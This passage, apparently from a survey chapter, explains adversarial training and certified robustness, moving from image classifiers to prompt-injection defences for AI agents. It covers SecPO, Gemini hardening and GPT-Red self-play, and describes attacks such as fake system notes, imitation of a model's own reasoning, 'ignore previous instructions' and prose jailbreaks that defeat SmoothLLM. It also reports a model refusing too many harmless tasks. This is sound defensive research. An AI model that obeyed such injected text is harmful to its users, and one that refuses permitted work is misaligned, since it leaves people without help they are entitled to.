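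min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

As before, x is an image, y its correct label and δ the change to the image. The model's weights are θ, D is the distribution that images and labels come from, and E is the average over D. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The inner max is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change, and the outer min is the developer's problem of finding weights for which even that change does little damage.

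One training step goes as follows. The training program takes a batch of images and moves each one to a random starting point inside the cap. It then runs projected gradient descent, repeating the update

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇ₓL for each pixel, α is the step size, and Π brings the image back within the cap. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a cap of 8. The program then computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It attacks the next batch using the new weights, so the attacks change as the model does.

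Each update in adversarial training uses only the one change that the attack found. Danskin's theorem shows that this still reduces the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the attack finds the true worst case. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, but the loss under attack fell steadily in the experiments.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training images. When Mądry and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, the network learned to handle that narrow set of altered images but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large enough, because some small networks trained on strong attacks put every image in the same class.

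### Seven years of progress on CIFAR-10

The 2017 model labelled 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. The strongest attack in the paper reduced the 2017 model's accuracy to 45.8%.

The best result since then comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). With the same cap of 8, the model classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It still led the RobustBench ranking in April 2026. The second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but it is ranked at 73.10% because an attack adapted to its design lowered its accuracy further.

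This progress took a lot of computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that attacking each image in ten steps multiplies the computation in a training step by about 9. Their best model needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It also needed 300 million synthetic images because the original collection is small.

More computing power alone probably won't solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips.

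To find out why the curves level off, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. Assuming they would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. The curves level off partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now looked like something else. Without these images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The estimates for people are rough because there were only three raters, all from the team that built the model and so not very independent.

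### Changes the training did not cover

The objective covers only changes inside S. Mądry and colleagues tested larger changes on a second model, which they had trained on handwritten digits with changes to each pixel capped at 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The model did as well or better against smaller changes, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after changes exceeded 0.3. Some fall is unavoidable, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole image a uniform grey.

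The digit model did better against attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm, which measures the total change across the image rather than the largest change to any single pixel. It kept fairly good accuracy without having trained on such attacks. Robustness can therefore extend beyond the training attacks, but developers have to test how far. This training does not optimise the model to resist a sticker on a road sign, for example.

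### What has to change for agents

For an agent, developers have to replace the set of allowed changes, the inner attack and the loss.

Text has no useful equivalent of the pixel cap, since one added word can reverse the meaning of an email. Developers therefore limit where an attacker can write. When training Mara's email agent, they might let the attacker write anything in the body of one incoming email but nothing in her request or the developer's instructions. They can also cap the length of the text. These limits are realistic, but they still allow far more possible attacks than any program could search.

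Because gradients work poorly on text, most developers have language models write the attacks for the inner step. This is slower and gives less assurance that the attacks are close to the worst case.

The loss has to change for agents because an email summary has no single correct label, and many different summaries would serve the user equally well. Developers can train the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that follows the injected instruction, or reward it for finishing the task without being hijacked.

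### Preference training in SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign

SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train on such preferences. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta-SecAlign builds its training data. Each ordinary example has a user's instruction and some data to apply it to. Meta-SecAlign creates an injection by copying the instruction from another example into the data, using a fixed template. The good response answers the user's instruction, and the bad response answers the injected one. The original model generates both by answering each instruction separately, so nobody has to write them by hand. The untrusted data also goes in its own message type, which marks it as text the model should not obey.

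Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an input x, let g(x) be the log-probability of the good response minus the log-probability of the bad one. A positive g means that the model favours the good response. Let g₀(x) be the same quantity for the original model, before training. The loss for an injected input x_inj is

−log σ( β [ g(x_inj) − g₀(x_inj) ] ),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly an example loses influence once the model has improved on it. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good response more than the original model did.

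Meta-SecAlign works well against fixed attacks. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that it cut the attack success rate for Qwen3.6-27B from 26.9% to 2.2%. But when they let a search program make up to 800 attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 78.8% of cases, compared with 81.3% without the defence.

Attackers who have the model's weights can also use gradients to craft attacks. Pandya and colleagues published such an attack in 2025, and Kurakin and colleagues note that these methods work only on models with public weights. Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so gradient attacks are a realistic threat for anyone who builds an agent on it. Chen and colleagues leave them out of their main threat model because they tend to produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch.

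### SecPO's changes to the loss and the attacks

Chen and colleagues blame Meta-SecAlign's weakness on its loss and on its weak training attacks, and SecPO changes both.

The problem with the loss is that it compares the new model with the original model on the injected input, which is exactly where the original behaves badly. SecPO compares it with how the original model behaves when there is no injection:

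−log σ( β [ g(x_inj) − g₀(x_clean) ] ),

where x_clean is the same input without the attacker's text. The aim is a model that treats an injected email as if the injection weren't there.

Suppose the original model strongly favours the good response to a clean email (g₀ = 100) but favours the bad response when the email contains an injection (g₀ = −50). Training then raises g to 0, so that the model is as likely to obey the attacker as the user. With β = 0.1, the value in DPO's σ is 0.1 × (0 + 50) = 5, and this training example has less than 1% of its maximum influence on the weights. In SecPO's loss the value is 0.1 × (0 − 100) = −10, and the example still has nearly its full influence. That influence falls to half its maximum only when g reaches 100, the original model's value for the clean email.

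SecPO's other change is closer to what Mądry and colleagues did. For each training example, a language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how well each attack worked. The program keeps the best one and repeats this 30 times, for 240 attempts in total. In one published example, the user asks for a program that finds prime numbers. The attack is a fake system note that requires an anagram of "fire" as a "final validation step". The full process took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues then reused the finished attacks to train the larger Qwen model, without searching for new ones.

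They tested the models against search programs and a trained attacker that they had not used in training. The table gives attack success rates in percent on 1,024 examples of ordinary instruction-following, without tools. The genetic search and TAP had 800 attempts per example, while PISmith, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, had 10.

| Model and attack | Meta-SecAlign | Strong training attacks, DPO loss | Strong training attacks, SecPO loss |
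|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, genetic search | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 8B, TAP | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 8B, PISmith | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 27B, genetic search | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 27B, TAP | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 27B, PISmith | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The highest rate for the Qwen model fell from 94.0% to 13.3%. The stronger training attacks and the new loss both helped in every row. The stronger attacks made the bigger difference for Llama, but the new loss contributed more for Qwen under the genetic search, perhaps because the reused attacks weren't made for that model.

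The protection carried over to agents, although the training data contained none. The genetic search succeeded in 7 of 80 AgentDojo cases (8.8%) within 800 attempts. The Qwen model also resisted every attack that hid instructions in images, even with 1,600 attempts, although it had trained only on text. The same attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal.

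The AgentDojo result probably overstates the model's safety somewhat. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the attacks, to match an earlier study, and a current model would probably find more that work. They also repeated the user's request in the prompt, which is itself a small defence.

Chen and colleagues found almost no loss of utility. Across six tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics, the Qwen model averaged 89.1%, compared with 88.9% before training. It also did as well as before on agent tasks where it had to change its plan after reading new information, such as a poor rating for a pair of shoes. But the training teaches the model to ignore every instruction in untrusted data, even when the user has asked it to do what an email says. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of the problem and say that handling them reliably is still an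 open question.

The attacks that still worked often resembled social engineering. In one, a user asked the agent to repair a Python environment, and a project file listed an unrelated coding job as a requirement for the tests to pass. The agent did both. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on one agent benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. An attacker could go further and plant a false bug report that contains no instructions, which might fool a careful programmer too. This is a little like the invalid images on CIFAR-10, where the attack changes the evidence and the right answer is no longer clear.

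### How Google hardened Gemini

Google was training Gemini against prompt injections before SecPO appeared. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this training for Gemini 2.5.

The team first generated many realistic conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information. Automated attackers then searched for injected text that made the model leak that information. To get an example of the right behaviour for each successful attack, the team added a warning about private data to the prompt, ran the model again and kept responses in which it did the user's task and ignored the attack. Finally, they trained the model to respond that way without the warning, and added a stage of reinforcement learning.

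The training included an email tool but left out a calendar tool, to test whether the protection generalised. In the tests, the attacker tried to get the model to leak a passport number through one tool or the other. The table gives the percentage of test conversations in which the best attack text succeeded.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email (in training), TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
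| Email (in training), actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email (in training), beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar (not in training), TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar (not in training), actor-critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar (not in training), beam search | 98.6 | 0 |

The training nearly eliminated successful beam search attacks, which use strings of random-looking tokens, on both tools. TAP and the actor-critic method produce attacks in ordinary prose, and these remained much more effective. TAP succeeded almost as often as before on the calendar tool, which the model hadn't trained on, so the resistance to TAP that the model gained on email barely carried over.

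The rates also understate the danger in one respect. Each of Google's figures is for a single text used in many conversations, whereas SecPO's tests searched for a new attack for each example. An attacker could therefore send the same successful email to thousands of people. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues tested the model without the other protections in Google's products.

They also replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, using tools that weren't in the training data. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, but a search for new attacks showed that this drop overstated the improvement.

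Shi and colleagues say that the training didn't noticeably harm Gemini's general abilities. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 scored about as well as other leading models on a public chatbot ranking. This evidence is weak because it doesn't compare the model with a version that lacked the training, and chatbot rankings are a poor measure of whether an agent finishes its tasks.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

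Google trained Gemini against a fixed set of attacks it had already collected. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which the attacker keeps learning too. The system uses self-play, meaning that attacker and defender models train against each other. The attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5.

In each round, the software picks an ordinary agent task, a place to insert the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as posting a secret key to a web address. The attacker might control the text of one search result or a few unimportant files, but it can't change the user's settings. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defending model, reads the result and revises the text. Automated checks reject the final version if it breaks the rules. Otherwise, the defending model continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if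 the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. Training then updates both models' weights.

When trained against only one defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a single style of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many models with different weaknesses. Over time it moved from crude commands like "ignore previous instructions" to attacks that imitate the defending model's private reasoning. For example, a search result might contain text that reads like the model's notes on what to do next, including a command to run, and the model treats those notes as its own.

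The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run. Outside the simulations, GPT-Red also tricked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It used a message with fake details that seemed to come from an administrator.

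OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, having already used earlier versions of GPT-Red on every main model since GPT-5.2. The tests gave these results:

- In a copy of the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6, and the rate had fallen with each new model.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all of the original human attacks from that contest, after the researchers corrected one grading error.
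- On attacks, datasets and types of task left out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.
- On fake-reasoning attacks in chat, it resisted 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

The left-out attacks are a hard test because many were the attacks that had worked best on earlier models, so an ordinary attacker would succeed less often. The human attacks are an easy test because contestants wrote them for older models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6. The contest copy is the most informative of the four tests, but GPT-Red was the attacker there too, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A different attacker of similar strength might find weaknesses that GPT-Red's attacks don't target.

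Chen and colleagues provide a small outside check on GPT-5.5, which earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train. In one agent benchmark, attacks from a fixed collection succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 7.6% of the time against their own Qwen model, though the two models used different agent software. On a separate test of legitimate tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% and Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0%. Claude's score was lower largely because it refused too many harmless tasks.

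### Whether the evidence carries over too

Adversarial training seems to transfer from image classifiers to agents. In SecPO's tests, stronger training attacks made the models more resistant to attacks not used in training, even when the loss stayed the same. In a controlled experiment by Wallace and colleagues, defenders that faced a learning attacker became more robust than those that faced a fixed one. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image classifiers when they replaced a one-step attack with a stronger one.

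However, the evidence for classifiers rests on the consistency of gradient-based attacks. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the attacks all reached nearly the same loss. This doesn't prove that no better attack exists, but it suggests that another laboratory using gradients would get about the same answer. There is no comparable result for injected text, and Gemini 4 Argon seemed almost unbreakable until Kurakin and colleagues used Argon itself as the attacker.

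Outsiders also can't repeat most of the work on agents. Anyone can download the best CIFAR-10 models and run AutoAttack on them. Outsiders can attack Gemini and GPT-5.6, but they can't rerun the adversarial training or remove it to see how much it helped. According to Chen and colleagues, companies' full recipes remain proprietary. The main exception is SecPO, whose code, training attacks, models and AgentDojo attack are public. The AgentDojo attack costs less than $200 to run on all 80 cases with cheaper models.

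Even a public agent result may not stay valid for long, because attackers can switch to a more capable language model as soon as one comes out. Developers would need to repeat the test each time, even if they hadn't changed the agent. By contrast, a CIFAR-10 model's measured accuracy should fall only if someone finds a better way to search within the fixed cap of 8 on pixel changes.

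## Certificates: proving that bounded attacks fail

A certificate covers every attack within its stated limit, including those nobody has invented yet. A stronger attack within that limit therefore can't lower certified robustness, though it can lower the measured robustness of an adversarially trained model.

A certificate applies to a limited set of attacks, such as all changes to an image up to a certain total size. The limit is necessary because an attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can turn a photograph of a stop sign into one of a speed-limit sign, and a good classifier should then change its answer. The proof has to cover every attack in the set without trying them one by one.

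Some methods produce certificates by analysing the network itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method of this kind had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Such networks were too small for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their own method, randomized smoothing, works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's answers.

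### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing takes a vote among noisy copies of an image x, each labelled by the ordinary classifier f. The vote is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) and independent for each pixel, with standard deviation σ.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the new copies form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. When δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap almost completely. If the classifier assigns a large majority of the first cloud to one class, it must therefore assign most of the second cloud to that class too.

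To turn this into a proof, suppose there are two classes and f labels a share p_A of the copies of x correctly. Nothing else is known about f, so the proof has to assume that its errors lie wherever they help the attacker most. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its errors on the side towards which the attacker is pushing the image. For that classifier, the correct share of the copies of x + δ is

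Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The correct class still wins if this share is above one half, which happens when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. With more than two classes, let p_B be the share of the runner-up. The certified radius is then

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

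and no change with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the answer of g.

For example, let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, measured with brightness on a scale of 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of this size could alter one pixel by about 163 steps, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each.

The certificate in the example covers fewer attacks than it may seem to. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the cap in the adversarial training experiments allowed an attack to move all of them by 8 steps. That gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, which is too large for the certificate to cover.

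### Accuracy, cost and what the radius leaves out

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error. If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.89 instead of 0.9, and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.61. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same label, the certified radius would be only about 1.6 at this noise level.

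Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 74% and 64% at the same radii. On CIFAR-10, *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports certified accuracy up to 6.4% higher than that of an earlier leading method, with the largest gain at a radius of 0.5.

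Recent systems get much of their accuracy from a denoiser, a second network that cleans up each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. In the ImageNet tests of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. Each certificate takes 10,000 runs of such a pipeline. If an agent took 20 steps to finish a task and each step needed as many runs, the task would require 200,000 calls to a far larger model.

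More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. In 2019 the smoothed ImageNet classifiers labelled 67% of unattacked images correctly with σ = 0.25, but only 44% with σ = 1.

The radius is also only a proxy for the changes people care about. For example, slightly brightening a whole photograph can exceed it, although no one would mind.

### What counts as a small change to a text

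For text, it is hard to find even a reasonable proxy for whether a change is harmless. A limit on the number of changed words would let an attacker delete "not" from "do not pay this invoice" but forbid adding a harmless five-paragraph legal notice at the bottom of the same email.

Researchers have certified text classifiers against narrower sets of changes, mainly the replacement of words with synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) does this for language models, and gives the example of an airline review where a single synonym can flip the model's judgement of whether the review is positive. But attackers have little reason to use only synonyms. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that the changes don't need to be hard to notice, and that the added text can be longer than the original request.

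The output also makes smoothing difficult, because smoothing counts votes and two runs of a language model rarely produce identical text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses another model to group answers that mean the same thing, so that the votes can be counted. The result then depends on how that model groups the answers.

The problem is harder still for an agent that reads arbitrary web pages. An image certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker slightly alters an original image. When an attacker emails Mara, there is no original email to measure the change against, because the attacker wrote all of it. A designer could treat the prompt without the email as the original and cap the email's length, but an injection can be a single sentence, and a cap short enough to exclude it would make the agent useless for reading mail.

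A proof can cover a set of attacks too large to test if its members share a property that the proof can use. The images within a radius of 0.64 are too numerous to test, but smoothing covers them all because their noisy copies overlap. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that an attacker with 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 can choose among 10^250 strings. That number alone does not rule out a proof, but no one has found a comparable property in arbitrary emails.

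### SmoothLLM and its assumption about fragile attacks

The two best-known attempts to certify language models both defend against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Each uses a property that lets one proof cover many attacks.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SmoothLLM* that the strings greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds to a harmful request usually stop working when about a tenth of their characters are changed. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of the user's prompt, randomly changes a percentage q of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each response as harmful or not, and the system returns one of the responses with the majority label.

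The proof assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the string, Robey and colleagues calculate α, the probability that one altered copy no longer produces a harmful response. The probability that the vote stops the attack is then

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

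where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

With α = 0.8 and N = 10, the vote succeeds about 99% of the time. If α is only 0.4, it succeeds about 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more likely, so it helps only if the attack is fragile.

In the original tests, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two small models of the time. Randomly replacing characters in more than six copies of the prompt reduced both rates to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which tuned strings against a version of the defence that gradients could pass through, but it did no better than the ordinary attack. The defence also lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

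However, the proof covers only strings that are k-unstable, not every string up to a certain length, and an attacker doesn't have to use a k-unstable one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that the k-instability assumption rarely holds exactly, even for GCG. The attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change, but never reaches zero. In one fit for Llama 2, it drops below 5% at six changed characters and levels off at about 1.3%.

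They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that after at least k changes the attack still works with probability at most ε. This is more realistic, but ε has to be measured using known attacks on a particular model. The resulting number describes those attacks well but gives no guarantee against new kinds, which was the main reason to want a certificate. They also tested only models with 7 billion parameters and an attacker who didn't adapt.

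Attacks in ordinary prose break the assumption, because a role-play story that persuades a model to help still makes sense with a few spelling mistakes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026) tested SmoothLLM and five other defences on six open-weight models, using 100 such jailbreaks from public sources. They report that SmoothLLM's random character changes made the attacks succeed more often than with no defence, even though nobody had tuned the attacks to beat SmoothLLM.

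Other researchers have replaced the random characters with rewording. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a method that votes over paraphrases and summaries of the prompt, which reduces utility less than random characters do. But no parameter measures how far a paraphrase moves a text, as σ does for noise added to an image, and Pratap and colleagues note that the method has no formal guarantee.

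### Erase-and-check and its growing number of checks

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, needs no assumption about fragility. Suppose an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful request P to get it past a safety filter. The defence erases the last token and runs the filter on what remains, then erases the last two, and so on up to d. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is exactly P, so if the filter flags P, the defence is certain to block every attack of this type on P.

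This is a certificate over a stated set of attacks, and 20 extra checks cover roughly 10^100 possible endings. Certified accuracy is also easy to measure, because it can't be lower than the filter's accuracy on harmful requests with nothing added. The filter's accuracy on those requests was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2, and 100% on 120 test prompts for a smaller model trained for the job.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, defending against an attack at the end takes 21 checks, and defending against one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt takes about 2,000. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens freely, there are more than 10^20 versions to check. With the small filter, protection against 4 scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds per prompt, and protection against 6 took 28 seconds.

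Every check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake, because one flag is enough to reject it. Kumar and colleagues still correctly classified 97% of safe prompts when they used the Llama 2 filter and erased up to 20 tokens from the end. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) later found that erase-and-check was the strongest of the defences it tested against three established attacks, but significantly reduced helpfulness.

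Like SmoothLLM, erase-and-check does not protect against a jailbreak whose whole text is the attack. In a role-play story, there may be no short piece whose removal leaves a plainly harmful request. When Pratap and colleagues varied how much the defence erased, the success rate of their jailbreaks did not change. This result does not contradict the theorem, because the jailbreaks did not meet its condition.

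The method is also a poor fit for prompt injection, because it relies on the filter classifying the bare request as harmful. A request to forward a bank email isn't harmful in itself, and erasing parts of the prompt doesn't show who made the request.

### Sorting an unbounded attack space into six mechanisms

If injections can't be bounded by length or distance, perhaps they can be sorted into a small number of types. Damianakis and Psounis attempt this with PIAtlas, a taxonomy based on how an attacker constructs the injected text. It leaves aside what the attacker wants and whether the text arrives by email or on a web page. They argue that a model in effect makes six decisions before acting on an instruction, and that every injection works by manipulating at least one part of the text on which these decisions depend:

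- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to anyone inspecting it
- the reason to comply
- the situation or role that the model is in
- the form of the response

For example, using the contest template to tell an agent it is inside a simulation would probably count as manipulating the situation, and GPT-Red's imitations of the model's own reasoning would probably count as manipulating the apparent source. An attack often combines several kinds of manipulation.

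To compare the taxonomy with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled thousands of them. They found that common agent benchmarks test only part of the taxonomy, and that contestants who adapted their attacks favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks neglect. A developer could at least use PIAtlas to check that a defence has been tested against all six mechanisms.

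But the six mechanisms don't bound the set of attacks, because each covers an unlimited number of texts. Resisting a thousand fake system messages doesn't prove that an agent will resist the next one. Damianakis and Psounis call their coverage a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee, and plan to update the taxonomy as new exploits appear. They also suspect that successful attacks of the same kind lie close together in a suitable numerical representation of text. If that were true, it might one day give a useful notion of distance. So far, when they grouped attacks by their representations alone, the groups agreed with the taxonomy about halfway between chance and a perfect match, which is far too loose for a proof.

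### A certificate for tool choice that measures failure

Some recent work applies the word "certificate" to agents but gives it a weaker meaning. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, study agents that pick tools from a public registry, where anyone can publish a tool with a misleading name or description. They note that such descriptions have no natural perturbation radius. Instead of bounding the attack, they generate plausible misleading tools with a language model, run 1,000 trials and calculate a statistical bound on how often the agent chooses correctly.

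When the misleading tools carried labels such as "v2" or "[official]", Yeon and colleagues estimated with 95% confidence that the agent's true success rate was at most about 20%. Crowding the registry with near-copies of the right tool gave a similar figure. The test was strict, since one wrong choice in ten rounds failed the whole trial, and the models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

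This bound is an upper limit on success, so it certifies that the agents are fragile. It also holds only for tools drawn from the generator that Yeon and colleagues built, whereas a worst-case certificate would have to hold for any tool an attacker might publish.

### Properties of an agent that could be bounded

Proofs about agents become easier when they limit something other than the attacker's wording, such as the number of hostile sources. Suppose an agent draws on 20 stored notes, one of which an attacker wrote. The software asks the model the same question many times, each time showing it a different random selection of 4 notes, and takes the most common answer. Only 20% of the possible selections contain the hostile note, so the attacker can change at most 20% of the votes, however long or clever the note is. An answer that would have more than 70% of the votes without the attack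 would therefore still win.

With two hostile notes, the affected share rises to about 37%, so the answer would need about 87% of the votes to be certified. With three, the affected share exceeds half, and no certificate is possible.

*SMSR* (2026) uses an argument of this kind, called randomized ablation, to protect agent memory, with a bound on the number of entries an attacker controls. That bound has to be enforced, because an attacker who can write many entries under different names can exceed it. The model also has to perform its task with most of the entries missing. A related approach splits up the training data instead of the agent's memory, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses it to certify tool calls against poisoned training examples.

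Data in a fixed format can also be bounded. In *CAGE*, Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) consider a tool that returns a labelled record with numerical values, such as a risk score, and ask whether an action would still be allowed if the record were slightly wrong. In their example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction because a credit check returned a score of 0.46, which is under the 0.60 limit for credit checks. But the label may be out of date, and the score may really come from a sanctions check, where the limit is 0.52. The true score may also be up to 0.10 higher.

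Each error alone would be harmless, since 0.46 is below 0.52 and 0.56 is below 0.60. Together they produce 0.56, which is above the limit of 0.52, so CAGE refuses the action and refers it to a person. Delattre and colleagues prove that checking the two kinds of error separately can miss such combinations. CAGE instead tries every possible label and certifies the whole range of numbers for each.

When the system has only a learned model of the approval rule, CAGE can apply randomized smoothing to that model. Smoothing works here because there are only a few numbers to add noise to. Delattre and colleagues call smoothing infeasible for a classifier that reads the agent's whole transcript. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to the states that agents report to each other, treating them as lists of numbers. In CAGE, free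 text never reaches the part that makes the decision, so an injection can still influence which action the agent proposes, but not the check on that action.

Agents also take many steps, and a guarantee for one step weakens as the number of steps grows. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from the rule that if each turn stays safe with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones did, then all k turns stay safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 99%, the guarantee for 50 turns is only about 61%. The proof also requires a bound on what the attacker can write in each turn, which is the original difficulty. For robots, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists certificates for whole sequences of movements as future work, because tiny errors at each step can add up to a large drift.

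The set of permitted actions may be the easiest thing to bound. If Mara's agent can read mail and add calendar entries but has no tool for sending anything, no email can make it send a message, and proving this requires no knowledge of language models. But most useful agents need some dangerous tools, so the software around the model has to control when the model can use them.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) extends this idea to whole runs. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the agent's situation, and the method uses logs of past runs to estimate how each action tends to change them. It then builds a filter on the agent's actions and calculates an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within a task of limited length. The bound holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for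 any model whose actions pass through the filter. In one test, the researchers built a filter from the logs of a simple scripted agent and also applied it to three language models.

The certificate covers only harm that the chosen facts can describe. If none of them records whether a message is going to a stranger, the filter cannot distinguish the forwarded bank email from any other message. The certificate also assumes that the logs remain representative of what the tools do, which is risky if an attacker can change how a tool behaves.

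## Detectors and filters

A detector is a separate model or rule that flags or removes suspected attacks before or after the main model acts. Developers can add one to almost any product without changing the main model. For example, a company that builds an email agent on a commercial language model usually can't retrain the model against injections, because it doesn't have the weights, but it can run every incoming email through a detector first. Developers can also use detectors to screen training data and stored memories.

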